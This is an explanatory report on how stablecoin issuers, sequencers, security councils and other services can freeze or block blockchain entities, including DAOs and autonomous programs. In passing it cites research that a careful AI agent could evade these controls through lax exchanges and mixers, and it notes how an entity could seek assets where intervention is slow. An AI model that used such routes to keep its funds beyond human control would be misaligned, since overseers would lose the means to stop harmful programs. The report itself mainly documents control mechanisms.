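# Off-chain chokepoints: how people can freeze or cut off entities that live on a blockchain

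## How an on-chain entity works and what it needs from outside

An on-chain entity is an organisation or program whose money and rules sit in blockchain accounts and contracts. Some have thousands of members who vote on spending, while others are little more than a piece of software with a key. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, each with its own copy, so no bank or registrar has to run it. But on-chain entities still depend on services run by people, such as companies that issue dollar tokens, operators who put transactions in order, and exchanges that pay out ordinary money. A service is a chokepoint if the people who run it can stop an entity from holding, moving or using its assets.

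### Accounts, keys and contracts

Buterin's *Ethereum Whitepaper* (2014), the founding document of the Ethereum blockchain, treats a ledger as a state plus a rule for changing it. The state S is the list of who owns what. The rule takes the state and a transaction TX, and gives back either a new state or an error:

APPLY(S, TX) → S′ or ERROR

If Alice and Bob have $50 each and Alice sends Bob $20, the new state is Alice $30, Bob $70. If Alice tries to send $70 instead, the result is an error and nothing changes. A bank's books work the same way, except that the bank alone applies this rule and can turn down a valid payment. On a blockchain, every computer with a copy of the books applies the rule, so a payment is refused only if the rule forbids it or whoever picks the transactions leaves it out.

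An ordinary Ethereum account starts with a private key, a random number of 64 hexadecimal digits. Software derives a public key from the private key and an address from the public key, and nobody can work backwards to the private key. Other people can see the address and send funds to it. The private key signs transactions, which proves that they came from the account's owner. According to *Ethereum accounts*, a page of the ethereum.org documentation, users never hold cryptocurrency itself, only keys, while the funds stay on the ledger. A thief who copies the key can therefore spend the funds, and the owner may be unable to move them even with a valid key.

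The second type of account is a smart contract, a program at its own address that can hold money. It has no private key; its code determines what money can leave. Nobody can edit that code after launch, but the developers may have built in an admin key that can pause the contract or change how it works. A contract acts only when a transaction from an ordinary account reaches it, so even the most automated contract depends on a person or program with a key and an internet connection. Controlling an ordinary account requires only its key, so an AI agent can do it too, although the documentation describes these accounts as managed by humans.

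Ether on Ethereum and bitcoin on Bitcoin are native assets, which are coins built into the chain that no company issues. The chain's own rule governs their transfer. An issued token is instead a contract that holds a table of balances, and people pay with it by calling the contract's transfer function with the recipient's address and an amount. Whoever writes the contract sets the conditions for a transfer. The big issuers of stablecoins, tokens meant to hold the value of a currency, wrote their contracts so that they can block addresses. Ether has no such condition because its transfers don't go through an issuer's contract.

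The best-known on-chain entities are decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization* (Hassan and De Filippi, 2021) defines a DAO as a blockchain-based system through which people govern themselves by self-executing rules, independent of central control. In the pure form, a contract holds the treasury, members vote, and the contract pays out when a vote passes. Nouns, a well-known DAO, works roughly like this, though its founders can veto a payment. Other DAOs are less automatic. According to *What is a DAO?*, also from ethereum.org, the funds can sit in a "multisig", a wallet that needs several signatures, which 5 to 20 publicly known members share and operate by hand after each vote. Hassan and De Filippi leave open whether a DAO must run without any human intervention or only without depending on a small group, a difference that matters in practice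 because a court can give orders to five named signers.

On base chains such as Ethereum and Bitcoin, operators decide which transactions enter each block and in what order. Ethereum's operators are called validators, and Bitcoin's are called miners. A layer-2 network is a faster, cheaper chain that processes transactions separately and records the results on a base chain. A sequencer, often run by a single company, orders the layer-2 network's transactions. Base, a layer-2 network on Ethereum, currently has one active sequencer, although users can also submit transactions through contracts on Ethereum itself.

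### The path of a payment

Suppose a DAO on Ethereum wants to pay a hosting company 1,000 USDC, a dollar stablecoin issued by Circle, for a few months of servers.

The entity first has to decide on a payment. Members open a website to read the proposal and vote, or, in a more automated entity, a program reads balances and prices and picks the payment. Whoever runs the website can take it down, and whoever rents out the program's server can switch the server off. If the contract releases money only under some outside condition, such as ether trading above a certain price, it also needs a price oracle, a service that writes such data into contracts. The oracle's operators can stop supplying that data.

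Signing is the only step that needs nobody outside, just a key and a computer, which can be offline. With a multisig, though, enough signers have to agree, so a few can block a payment by declining. The signed message contains the recipient, the amount, a serial number so that nobody can replay it, and the most the sender will pay in fees. The sender owes the fee in ether, even when sending stablecoins. *Transactions*, another ethereum.org page, gives the example of a plain transfer of ether, the cheapest case. The transfer uses 21,000 units of "gas", the measure of computation, and at 200 billionths of an ether per unit the fee is 0.0042 ether. The network destroys 0.00399 of that and the validator keeps 0.00021. An entity that holds only stablecoins must therefore get a little ether, or find someone to pay the fee for it, before it can move anything.

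Next the transaction has to reach the network through a node, a computer that runs the blockchain's software. Most wallets connect by default to a hosted node provider such as Infura or Alchemy. A node run by someone else can refuse transactions that come from particular internet addresses or involve particular accounts, as *Take full control. Run your own node* points out.

The transaction then waits in a pool with everyone else's until a validator picks it. If one validator skips it, the next may include it, so validators can block it only if practically all of them refuse. On a layer-2 network with one sequencer, a single operator can block it, at least until the entity submits it through the base chain, which is slower. When a validator includes the payment, the USDC contract checks whether Circle has blocked the sender or the recipient, and the transfer fails if it has. The block becomes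 final after a while, and undoing a successful transfer would then take an attack on the network costing many billions of dollars.

The hosting company now has 1,000 USDC but pays its staff in dollars, so it will probably sell the tokens on an exchange. The exchange checks its customers' identities and can hold a deposit it finds suspicious. Alternatively, the hosting company may look up the DAO before accepting payment and refuse the order.

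### Four kinds of interference

Each of these refusals involves freezing an asset, refusing a transaction, cutting off information, or refusing to trade. They affect the key holder in very different ways.

Freezing a token essentially means blocking its movement to and from specific addresses, as Weeks and Kharif explain in *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto* (2026). The entity's key still produces valid signatures, but they can't move that token. Opening a new address doesn't help, because the freeze stops the entity from moving its tokens there. The entity can escape only by swapping the tokens for another asset before the freeze takes effect. In a seizure, the issuer goes further and moves the tokens, or destroys them and issues new ones to somebody else. Freezes and seizures affect only that one asset, so ether at the same address stays spendable. After thieves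 emptied wallets at the exchange Binance in October 2026, they kept about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin that no issuer could freeze, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026).

A refused transaction normally just delays the entity, because its key still works and one willing validator is enough to process the transaction. The entity can be stopped if everyone who orders transactions refuses, or if the rules of the chain itself change. Such a rule change has been used on a native asset. In 2016 a fund called TheDAO collected about $150 million from 11,000 investors, and an attacker used a bug in its code to take $50 million. Ethereum's community then altered the chain to restore the money, which the attacker could not prevent despite holding a key.

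Cutting off information usually does less damage. An entity that loses its website or its hosted node can still sign payments with its private key, but the key doesn't show its balance or latest transactions. Replacements are easy to find. *Nodes as a service* lists about thirty providers, and switching takes roughly a line of code. Running a node at home takes a consumer-grade computer and no ether. A contract that won't pay without a fresh price is more vulnerable, because no key can replace the missing price, and the money may be stuck until the oracle resumes.

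When suppliers and exchanges refuse to trade with an on-chain entity, it keeps its tokens and can still send them to any address. If one supplier refuses, the entity has to look for another. If nearly all refuse, it can buy almost nothing, so its balance is worth very little in practice even though no one has frozen it. The more sellers accept crypto without asking who is paying, the less a refusal to trade resembles a freeze.

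### How much a power hits and who can trigger it

Any chokepoint can be described by how much it affects and who can trigger it. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026), a study of emergency powers on blockchains, calls these *scope* and *authority*. Scope ranges from a single address, through one feature of an application, a whole application and one asset, up to an entire chain. Authority can be a fixed set of key holders, a committee with delegated powers, or a vote.

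A stablecoin issuer needs only a few people to block a single address. A small group can also stop a whole network, as BNB Chain's validators did in October 2022 after a $570 million exploit, which halted unrelated users' payments too. Committees can also intervene. The security council of Arbitrum, a layer-2 network, used its emergency powers to recover $30 million linked to the Binance theft, as Brooks reported in *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (2026). The rescue of TheDAO's money, by contrast, changed a whole chain and needed broad agreement.

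Elem and Talmon classify Tether's freezes under both "asset" and "account", which is probably right because the issuer can freeze any unit of the token, but each freeze applies to particular addresses. It helps to distinguish what a power could affect from what it usually affects.

They also write the trade-off down as a cost that the designer of an emergency power m would want to keep low:

ExpectedCost(m) = CentralizationCost(m) + Σₕ Pr[h] · (Time(m) · DamageRate(h) + BlastRate(m))

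Here h runs over the possible incidents, each with its probability. Time is how long the power takes to contain the incident, DamageRate is the loss per unit of time until then, and BlastRate is the harm to bystanders. Authority mostly affects Time, and scope mostly affects BlastRate. CentralizationCost applies even if nothing goes wrong, because users trust a system less when they know somebody can override it. The formula counts the harm to bystanders once per incident, so it treats halting a chain for three days as no worse for them than halting it for an hour. This simplification seems doubtful.

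The formula is for designers who want to stop thieves. An entity that wants to stay out of reach would use it to look for assets and chains where the power to intervene is slow or missing. In Elem and Talmon's sample, key holders took a median of about 30 minutes to act, while votes took days to weeks, so funds that can be moved in minutes would be gone before a vote finished. A vote can still recover funds that have already been frozen. In December 2025, about a month after an exploit, Gnosis Chain changed its rules by vote to recover $9.4 million in frozen funds.

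### Whether anyone can stop an on-chain entity

People have claimed that DAOs can't be regulated since the concept first appeared. Hassan and De Filippi trace DAOs back to the "decentralized autonomous corporations" that enthusiasts discussed in 2013, and quote one enthusiast, S. Larimer: "you don't want to regulate them, and happily you can't".

Marino and Juels (2026) take a similar view of the technology in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm*, and it worries them. They argue that ordinary money has to pass through banks, so banks and governments can watch a payment, halt it or freeze the account. Blockchains rule this out by design. Nobody can freeze an account, reverse a transaction or delete a contract without taking control of most of the network's computers. If a harmful program runs on a blockchain, there may be no practical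 way to stop it, even after someone has noticed the harm.

The opposite view is that nearly every practical use of an on-chain treasury depends on someone who can block it, because people on blockchains rely on stablecoins, exchanges, sequencers and hosted nodes. Weeks and Kharif describe "near-total control" by Tether and Circle over the tokens they created, and the two companies' main coins make up 86% of all stablecoins in circulation.

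Marino and Juels accept much of this. They agree that exchanges are points of control, and so are custodial wallets, where a company keeps its customers' keys. They also note that stablecoin issuers can freeze funds selectively, and suggest that issuers demand proof of human approval for odd-looking payments. But they argue that a careful agent can get around these controls by using exchanges with lax identity checks, mixers that obscure who paid whom, and stablecoins. Stablecoins are a strange choice because they have a freeze built in, but Marino and Juels reason that money launderers do well with them anyway, which suggests that issuers have trouble telling whom to freeze. That is a fair point about detection, but an issuer that knows the address can still freeze the funds.

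Much of the disagreement goes away once the asset is specified. The claim that nobody can freeze an asset is nearly true of ether that an entity holds with its own key on a base chain with many independent validators, and the main exception is the 2016 rescue. The claim is false of USDC, which its issuer can freeze. The remaining disagreement is about how much an entity can do with native assets alone, which is a question of fact. An entity that keeps ether, runs its own node and buys from people who accept ether faces little risk from an issuer, but a fall in the price of ether reduces its ability to pay bills set in dollars. An entity that keeps USDC on a layer-2 network and reaches it through a website and a hosted node may depend on four separate companies for a single payment.

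## Stablecoin issuers: freezing and destroying tokens at an address

Tether, which issues the dollar token USDT, and Circle, which issues USDC, have nearly the same technical power to block an address, but until October 2026 they had very different rules for using it.

### The blacklist in the contract

Besides the table of balances, the contracts for USDT and USDC keep a blacklist of the addresses that the issuer has blocked, and they consult it before every transfer. This pseudocode leaves out much of what the real contracts do, but it shows the logic of a freeze:

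```
transfer(sender, recipient, amount):
    if blacklist[sender]:                        fail
    if token is USDC and blacklist[recipient]:   fail
    if balance[sender] < amount:                 fail
    balance[sender]    = balance[sender] - amount
    balance[recipient] = balance[recipient] + amount

freeze(address):        # issuer only
    blacklist[address] = yes

unfreeze(address):      # issuer only
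    blacklist[address] = no

destroy(address):       # USDT only, issuer only
    if not blacklist[address]:                   fail
    total_supply     = total_supply - balance[address]
    balance[address] = 0
```

The token contract's check doesn't depend on who or what controls the address, so it works the same way on a person's wallet, a company's multisig and a contract that holds a DAO's treasury. If the treasury is frozen, the DAO's members can still vote for a payment and their contract can still attempt it, but the token contract will reject the transfer.

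Sources disagree about whether a frozen address can still receive USDT. BlockSec, a blockchain security company, says such an address can neither send nor receive it. *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025*, a study by AMLBot, which sells compliance checks, mentions only a block on transfers from the address. The code that Tether published for Ethereum supports AMLBot's description, because its transfer function checks only whether the sender is frozen. USDC's contract checks both the sender and the recipient. Customers of a frozen entity can therefore keep paying it USDT that it can't use, whereas a payment in USDC fails and the customer keeps the money.

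Only the owner of USDT's contract can blacklist an address, remove one from the blacklist or destroy a balance, and the owner is a multisig that several Tether officials share. AMLBot reports that Circle's compliance team holds the necessary keys for USDC. Circle can also pause the whole contract, stopping every USDC transfer on that blockchain. Each blockchain has its own copy of the contract and its own blacklist, so an issuer has to block a holder separately on each one.

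Tether can seize tokens by destroying them and issuing replacements at another address. It first has to blacklist the address that holds them, since the function that destroys tokens fails otherwise. It then sets the address's balance to zero, which reduces the total supply, and creates the same number of new tokens elsewhere, such as at an address that belongs to the police or to the victim of a theft. In a 2024 fraud case described by AMLBot, the FBI traced stolen bitcoin to addresses on the Tron blockchain. Tether froze the USDT there at the FBI's request, then issued new tokens to repay the victim. According to BlockSec, Tether doesn't need a court order to freeze tokens, but there is typically one before it destroys and reissues them.

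### From request to freeze

Most of Tether's freezes start when police trace money to an address and ask Tether to block it. BlockSec reports that a request from an agency's official email domain is enough if it gives legal grounds, and that in urgent cases Tether has acted on an informal email before receiving the formal documents. Over three years, Tether processed more than 900 requests, about 460 of them from US agencies. EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide by a law firm that handles crypto fraud, reports that Tether works with more than 340 agencies in 65 countries.

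Other freezes start from a sanctions list, Tether's own tracing, or a victim's report. Since December 2023 Tether's policy has been to freeze every address on the sanctions list of the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), and it blocked 161 addresses when the policy began. The T3 Financial Crime Unit, which Tether runs with Tron and the tracing company TRM Labs, looks for the proceeds of thefts and scams, sometimes before any agency has asked. In July 2025 an exchange customer reported a hack, and Tether froze $85,877 without a court order.

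Several people at Tether have to approve each freeze. On Tron, which carries more than half of all USDT, one signer submits the freeze and a second confirms it, up to 44 minutes later according to BlockSec. The freeze starts as soon as the second signature takes effect. Tether doesn't warn the holder beforehand or hear objections.

Some targets move their money before the freeze takes effect. AMLBot estimates that about $78 million has escaped since 2017 during the delay between the signatures a freeze requires. That is small beside the billions Tether has frozen, but it excludes money that left while investigators were still tracing it. Tether confirmed the delay but defended it on the grounds that requiring several approvals prevents any one official from freezing an address alone.

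*Onchain enforcement* (Monteoliva 2025), a study by the head of the blockchain risk company Range, looked at how issuers treat addresses on the OFAC list. Issuers froze most of the addresses they acted on within a week, and often within a day, though a few took months or years. But only 32 of 88 sanctioned stablecoin addresses were on a blacklist at all. Tether and Circle had each blocked 16 and missed at least 55. These gaps are hard to reconcile with Tether's policy of freezing every listed address, and they suggest that deciding to freeze is usually the slow part.

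### How much the issuers have frozen

Freezes leave a public record on the blockchain, so outsiders can count them. BlockSec's *Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk and Treasury Security Management Whitepaper* also has a figure for spring 2026.

| Issuer and period | Source | Addresses | Amount frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tether, 2025 | BlockSec | 4,163 | $1.26 billion |
| Tether, 2023–2025 | AMLBot | 7,268 | $3.29 billion |
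| Circle, 2023–2025 | AMLBot | 372 | $109 million |
| Tether, 30 days to 8 April 2026 | BlockSec | 962 | $228 million |
| Tether, a 12-month period ending in 2026 | EMM Legal | 4,858 | $2.24 billion |

AMLBot says Tether has frozen about 30 times as much money as Circle and blocked about 30 times as many addresses. The ratio is right for money, but AMLBot's own counts give about 20 for addresses. The period is also less exact than its label suggests, because the charts show running totals that start in 2018 for Tether and 2020 for Circle and end in October 2025. It is also unclear how many addresses Circle has blocked, since Monteoliva's percentages imply about 560 but the same article elsewhere gives more than 2,700 on Ethereum alone. Tether is far ahead on any of these counts. More USDT than USDC is in circulation, but the difference in supply is far less than thirtyfold.

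Most of the frozen money is at a few addresses. In BlockSec's data for 2025, 275 addresses with more than $1 million each held three quarters of the frozen value, and the largest single freeze was about $50 million. Another 1,404 addresses, a third of the total, were empty when Tether blocked them. BlockSec says these addresses had already passed their money on, and that blocking them stops anyone from using them again. Monteoliva reports many more empty addresses, over 6,000 out of some 8,000, but also counts 7,107 addresses with frozen assets, and those two counts can't both be right. The number of blocked addresses is a poor measure of how much money an issuer has stopped.

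Tether froze $1.26 billion of USDT in 2025 and destroyed $698 million, including $239 million in June in just 21 operations. BlockSec notes that Tether usually destroys a balance some time after freezing it, so part of the $698 million probably came from freezes in earlier years, and some of the money frozen in 2025 was still awaiting a decision. Dividing one figure by the other therefore doesn't establish BlockSec's conclusion, repeated by EMM Legal, that more than half of frozen USDT was eventually destroyed. Tether typically reissues destroyed tokens to victims or the authorities, so the money isn't necessarily lost.

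Tether froze funds at a faster pace in 2026. It froze an average of $105 million a month in 2025, and more than twice that in the 30 days to 8 April 2026. Large actions account for much of the increase. EMM Legal's 12-month total is 78% above BlockSec's 2025 total by value, but only 17% above it by number of addresses. In January, Tether froze $182 million at five addresses on Tron, and in April it froze $344 million in an operation with OFAC that Belfer Center's *Is the United States’ Big Bet on Stablecoins* links to Iran's central bank. During the Binance theft in October 2026, Tether froze more in half an hour than in all of 2025.

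### How often a freeze ends

Two figures for the chance of getting a USDT address unblocked seem to conflict. BlockSec's table for 2025 shows 383 removals from the blacklist, equal to 9.2% of the addresses Tether added that year. But BlockSec also gives a removal rate of 3.6%, which others have repeated.

The two figures count different things. Of the 383 removals, 150 involved addresses that Tether had blocked during 2025, which is 3.6% of 4,163. Another 231 involved addresses blocked in earlier years. The remaining two may be addresses that Tether unblocked and then blocked again, because BlockSec found two of those on Tron and counted each address only once elsewhere.

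Of the addresses blocked in 2025, Tether unblocked 3.6% before the year ended. An address blocked in December had only a few weeks to be included in that figure. EMM Legal misreads it as the share of blacklisted addresses that Tether has ever removed, which makes a holder's chances look worse than they are. Monteoliva counted 760 removals in total by late 2025, against somewhat more than 8,000 blocked addresses, or roughly 9%. That estimate is also rough, because it counts removals rather than addresses and combines several issuers, and because the article also claims that only Solana has had confirmed reversals.

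The 9% figure doesn't measure how often appeals succeed, because addresses may be unblocked for other reasons. Issuers don't explain removals, but Monteoliva suggests that some happened because the police were ready to take the money. Others may have been corrections of an issuer's own mistakes, as one of the addresses belonged to Circle's treasury. When Tether unblocked an address within the year, it took a median of 18 days and an average of 55, so a holder who hasn't heard back after a month or two may face a much longer wait. The longest freeze Monteoliva found that was later lifted lasted 1,400 days.

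### Tether's discretion and Circle's court orders

Tether's terms allow it to freeze tokens where the law requires it or where Tether, "in its sole discretion, determines it is prudent to do so". But AMLBot notes that Tether's policy for law enforcement calls for "proper legal process". It isn't clear from outside which standard Tether applies in a given case. Weeks and Kharif report criticism that Tether lets some suspicious tokens go and holds others indefinitely. Some customers told them that Tether charged a fee to return the money.

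Circle's policy was much narrower. It allowed Circle to block an address only to protect the security of the USDC network, for example if somebody stole the keys that create new tokens, or to comply with a law or a court order. In July 2020, the consortium that then governed USDC blocked an address holding $100,000 after a request from law enforcement, and its board had to approve the decision. Circle restated its position in an April 2026 blog post, *When Open Systems Are Tested*. Monteoliva classes 97% of Circle's freezes as "proactive", but the label seems to cover any address that isn't on the OFAC list, even if a judge ordered the freeze.

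The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) reports that prosecutors in New York State complained to US senators in January 2026 that Circle had refused to freeze USDC without a court order. A stablecoin payment takes seconds and a court order takes far longer, so the money may be gone when the order arrives. Many agencies may have stopped asking Circle for freezes. The tracing firm zeroShadow told Monteoliva that they generally avoid requesting temporary freezes from Circle because, unlike Tether, it is reluctant to issue replacement tokens, so a freeze does little for the victim. Some of the thirtyfold gap may therefore come from fewer requests rather than from Circle's refusals.

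The argument became public in April 2026, after thieves stole funds from Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, converted them into USDC and moved them to other chains. Many of Drift's customers blamed Circle for not intervening. According to Fortune (2026), Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, replied that a private company freezing users' money at its own discretion would face a "moral quandary". Blockworks' *Frozone of DeFi* adds that Circle would be liable if it froze funds in an apparent hack and the person moving them turned out to be their owner, so Allaire wants a law that protects issuers who act early in good faith. Circle also faces a lawsuit for not acting.

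Issuers have a reason to act quickly: they can lift a mistaken freeze, but stolen tokens are hard to recover once the thief has exchanged them for ether. This is a good argument for short freezes, but a weaker one for the freezes that issuers actually impose, which can last for months without explanation. A business that can't pay its staff during a freeze suffers losses that a later release doesn't undo. Circle's approach protects such a business better, but at the expense of theft victims.

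Circle's practice changed in October 2026, when it quickly froze $1.1 billion of USDC during the Binance theft at the request of Binance and the US government, before the court orders came. CoinLab's *Abu Dhabi court* (2026) reports that a judge ordered Circle and 17 other firms to keep the stolen tokens frozen. Circle may also start to issue replacements. AMLBot's study states that Circle has no way to destroy frozen tokens and reissue them, but *Circle Could Mint $1.17B in USDC After Binance Hack* (2026) explains that Circle could create new tokens to hand over even though it can't move the originals. The US Department of Justice is pursuing $1.17 billion of frozen USDC across 18 blockchains. Circle would presumably have to keep the originals frozen permanently, or it would owe the same dollars twice.

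An entity can no longer assume that Circle will wait for a court order before freezing tokens, but one emergency doesn't prove that Circle has abandoned its old policy. The theft was enormous, and the requests came from the owner of the money and from a government, so there was little doubt about whose tokens they were.

### What US and EU law require

The GENIUS Act, which became law in the United States in July 2025, is the country's first comprehensive federal law on stablecoins. It makes issuers financial institutions under the Bank Secrecy Act, with the same duties as banks to check customers and enforce sanctions. It also requires them to be technically able to carry out a "lawful order", which, as BlockSec's whitepaper explains, includes an order to seize, freeze or burn tokens or to prevent their transfer. An issuer therefore can't comply if its contract lacks any blocking power.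 Seizing and burning tokens seem to go beyond what Circle has done so far, and this requirement may be one reason it would consider replacing the frozen Binance tokens.

The Act requires issuers to obey lawful orders, but not to freeze tokens on suspicion. A lawful order must identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable precision and be open to review or appeal. A freeze that Tether makes on its own judgement, or after an email from a police officer, may have neither safeguard. Foreign issuers must register with a US banking regulator and show that they can comply, which matters for Tether because it is based outside the US.

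The Act isn't fully in force. It takes effect in January 2027, or earlier if regulators finish their rules sooner, and BlockSec says the transition period ends in mid-2028. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, thinks the Act leaves large gaps even then. It places duties on issuers but largely leaves out mixers, bridges between blockchains, and exchanges that run as smart contracts. The centre wants Congress to cover these services and to require a sanctions check whenever anyone creates, transfers or redeems a stablecoin. Checking every transfer would be a big change from today's blacklists, which stop only addresses that somebody has already identified.

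Illicit users still use stablecoins even though issuers can freeze or destroy them. The Belfer Center reports that 95% of the crypto that sanctioned entities received in 2025 arrived in stablecoins. These users apparently find a stable price worth the risk of a freeze. An honest entity could reasonably make the same choice, although it would lose more from a mistaken freeze if it kept everything at one address instead of several.

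The European Union regulates stablecoins under the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA). In October 2026 USDC became the first stablecoin to count as a "significant" e-money token under these rules, according to *USDC’s MiCA Upgrade Puts Europe at Stablecoin Center* (Brooks, 2026). The European Banking Authority now directly supervises Circle's reserves, liquidity and plans for paying holders back. This supervision mainly concerns whether holders can redeem each token for a euro or dollar, and has little to do with when Circle may block an address. Hong Kong's rules are closer to the American ones in this respect, since they require licensed issuers to fight money laundering and cooperate with regulators.

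### Disputed freezes

The best-documented complaint comes from Conduit, which uses stablecoins to move money across more than 100 countries. On 24 September 2025, Tether froze about $2.76 million of USDT at an address that Conduit describes as the equivalent of its operating bank account. Conduit sued in New York in October 2026, after more than a year without access to the money (Baird, 2026, *Conduit sues Tether over $2.76 million freeze*).

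The freeze apparently grew out of a Brazilian police investigation into Onix, a former customer of Conduit. Conduit argues that Onix stopped using its platform in April 2025, about a month before the address existed, and that none of Onix's money passed through the address. It also says that the police confirmed they had never flagged the address, and that a Brazilian court confirmed Conduit wasn't under investigation. InternetUA's *Conduit подала до суду на Tether через заморожені $2,76 млн у USDT* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the complaint, gives Conduit's explanation that the police sent the T3 unit a list of suspicious addresses and Tether then picked out more on its own, including Conduit's.

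If that is true, the mistake happened in a step that no police officer or judge had reviewed. The address had handled more than 4,400 transactions worth over $1.1 billion in four months, so it would have had links to many other addresses, some of them probably suspicious. Conduit says it lost business, laid off staff and closed offices. Its lawyers gave Tether five working days in August 2026 to release the money and, according to Conduit, got no reply. Conduit wants the tokens back, at least the same amount again in damages, and the profits Tether earned on the reserves behind them. The court has not yet ruled.

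The claim for profits highlights an awkward incentive, because Tether has no financial reason to end a freeze quickly. It invests the dollars behind its tokens and keeps the interest, even while the tokens are frozen. A normal holder could end that income by redeeming the tokens, but a holder whose tokens are frozen can't. Nobody has shown that this affects Tether's decisions, and $2.76 million is a trivial sum for the company.

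Riverstone Consultancy, a Texas company, has sued over about $44.7 million that Tether froze in April 2025 at the request of the Bulgarian police. It argues that a foreign police force should have gone through the formal channels for international legal assistance. AMLBot describes the complaint but gives no outcome. The same issue would come up in many of Tether's freezes, since Tether accepts direct requests from agencies in dozens of countries. A group of Thai businessmen has also gone to court over $42.4 million.

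A disputed freeze can end without years of waiting for a judgment. In October 2026, vaults of THORChain, a network for swapping coins between blockchains, were frozen and released the same month. THORChain is closer than Conduit or Riverstone to the kind of on-chain entity this report covers.

### What a holder can do, and what an ownerless entity can do

Monteoliva found no issuer with a published standard appeals process. EMM Legal advises holders to find out first who initiated the freeze, because an agency that requested it may have to agree to lift it. It then recommends writing to Tether with proof of where the money came from, what it was for and who ultimately owns it, and showing that any link to suspicious addresses was innocent. If the police requested the freeze, it recommends making the same case to them.

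As a last resort, a holder can go to court to claim ownership of the tokens, or to seek an urgent injunction if Tether is about to destroy them. Once Tether has destroyed the balance, the holder can only claim compensation, which EMM Legal considers harder to argue. The firm also warns that Tether can act faster than any court, so a holder who waits for an explanation may be too late.

An on-chain entity that isn't a legal person would struggle at almost every step of contesting a freeze. Suppose Tether freezes the USDT treasury of a DAO that has never registered as a company. The members could write to Tether, but a few hundred people who mostly know each other by screen names would have trouble proving who owns the money. A court might treat them as partners who own it jointly. They would then have to give their real names to sue, and might become personally responsible for the DAO's debts.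 Few members would think this worthwhile for a small treasury.

An autonomous program with no members or owner is in a worse position. It may be able to email Tether a full record of its transactions, since those are public. But it can't name a beneficial owner if there isn't one, and it can't sue unless the law recognises it as a party. Somebody else could sue on its behalf only by showing a right to the money. The person who launched the program may succeed by claiming to own the treasury, but the program then has an owner, and a court can give that owner orders.

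The entity could set up a company or foundation in advance to hold its tokens. It could then appeal a freeze in that organization's name, but the organization would have directors whom the authorities can find. Without such an organization, the entity's best hope is that the issuer notices the mistake unprompted or that a person with standing takes up its case. If neither happens, the freeze lasts as long as the issuer likes, and Tether can destroy frozen USDT.

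## Layer-2 networks: sequencers and security councils

Ether has no issuer that could freeze it, but an entity that keeps its ether treasury on a layer-2 network depends on two other groups. The sequencer's operator can delay its payments. A security council, a committee that can change the network's contracts in an emergency, may be able to take the ether. Arbitrum's council took stolen ether this way twice in 2026.

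### From the wallet to the base chain

When somebody pays on Arbitrum One, Arbitrum's main network, their wallet sends the signed transaction to the sequencer, which queues transactions first come, first served, according to Arbitrum's FAQ. The sequencer runs the transaction and announces the result on a public feed almost at once. At that point the user has only the promise of the sequencer's operator, known as soft finality, that the transaction will keep its place. According to Arbitrum's developer documentation, a separate program then compresses transactions into batches and posts them to Ethereum. Once Ethereum has finalised a batch, the operator can no longer change it.

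A sequencer can't forge a payment, because it doesn't have the user's key and the other computers that follow the chain would reject a false signature. But it can leave a transaction waiting, drop it without notice, or stop working, which halts everyone. Arbitrum runs several sequencer machines, but only one is active at a time. The rest are standbys for the same service, so they help if the active one crashes, but not if the service blocks a transaction.

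### Halts and filters

On 2 June 2024, the team behind Linea, a layer-2 network built by the software company Consensys, stopped the network's sequencer for about an hour and blocked a thief's addresses. The thief had drained about $6.8 million from Velocore, an exchange on the network. Some of the ether had already been moved to Ethereum, and no other Linea users could transact while the sequencer was down. The team later said it meant to give up these powers once the network was more decentralised.

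Operators also filter for commercial reasons. Sony's layer-2 network, Soneium, opened in January 2025. Its operator soon blocked trading in several memecoins that it considered infringements of intellectual property, while the rest of the network ran as normal.

Many halts are accidents. Base produced no blocks for 33 minutes on 5 August 2025, after its active sequencer fell behind and the system switched to a standby that wasn't ready. Arbitrum One stopped for 78 minutes on 15 December 2023 during a surge in traffic. Outages like these don't affect balances, and an entity that only pays a monthly hosting bill would hardly notice one. An entity that has borrowed against its ether is at greater risk, because it can't add collateral if the price falls during the outage.

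### Going around the sequencer

Forced inclusion lets a user submit a transaction through the base chain, which the sequencer doesn't control. If the sequencer ignores the transaction for long enough, the transaction enters the layer-2 network anyway.

Suppose the DAO from the earlier example keeps its 1,000 USDC on Arbitrum One, and at noon on Monday the sequencer won't process its payment to the hosting company. The DAO's software signs the payment, wraps it in an Ethereum transaction and sends it to Arbitrum's inbox, a contract on Ethereum that receives messages for the network. If the sequencer hasn't processed the payment within 24 hours, by about noon on Tuesday, anyone can call a function on Ethereum that puts it into Arbitrum's official order of transactions.

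Base's version of the rule has a 12-hour limit and comes from the OP Stack, the software Base was built on. The sequencer normally has to pick up messages from Ethereum within minutes to keep producing valid blocks. If it stalls completely, the computers that follow Base wait until about midnight on Monday and then build blocks from the Ethereum messages without the sequencer. On either network, the DAO needs ether on Ethereum itself to pay the fee there. An entity that keeps everything on the layer-2 network may not have any.

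A day's delay is tolerable when the DAO is paying a hosting bill, but too long when it must repay a loan before the lender sells the collateral. The waiting message is also public, so Circle would have a day to blacklist the DAO. Forced inclusion guarantees the payment a place in the order, but the USDC contract checks Circle's blacklist when the payment runs and would reject it if the DAO were listed.

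Some networks have lacked forced inclusion or had a weaker version of it. Linea had none in June 2024, so the people caught by its halt could only wait. ZKsync Era launched in 2023 with a queue on Ethereum, but the operator did not have to process the transactions in it. The research group L2BEAT grades layer-2 networks from Stage 0 to Stage 2. To reach Stage 1, a network must let users leave without the operator's cooperation. Base reached Stage 1 in April 2025 and was still working towards Stage 2 a year later.

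The rule protects users against the sequencer's operator. It doesn't protect them against people who can rewrite the inbox contract.

### What a security council can change

Holders of Arbitrum's ARB token elect the twelve members of its security council, whose names are public. Nine must sign an emergency action, so four can block one. The council exists mainly to fix software bugs before attackers find them. In September 2024 it fixed two that could have stopped ordinary users from transacting, according to its *Security Council Emergency Action Transparency Report*. Announcing the fix and holding a vote beforehand would have shown attackers where to look. The network's constitution instead requires the council to explain its emergency actions afterwards.

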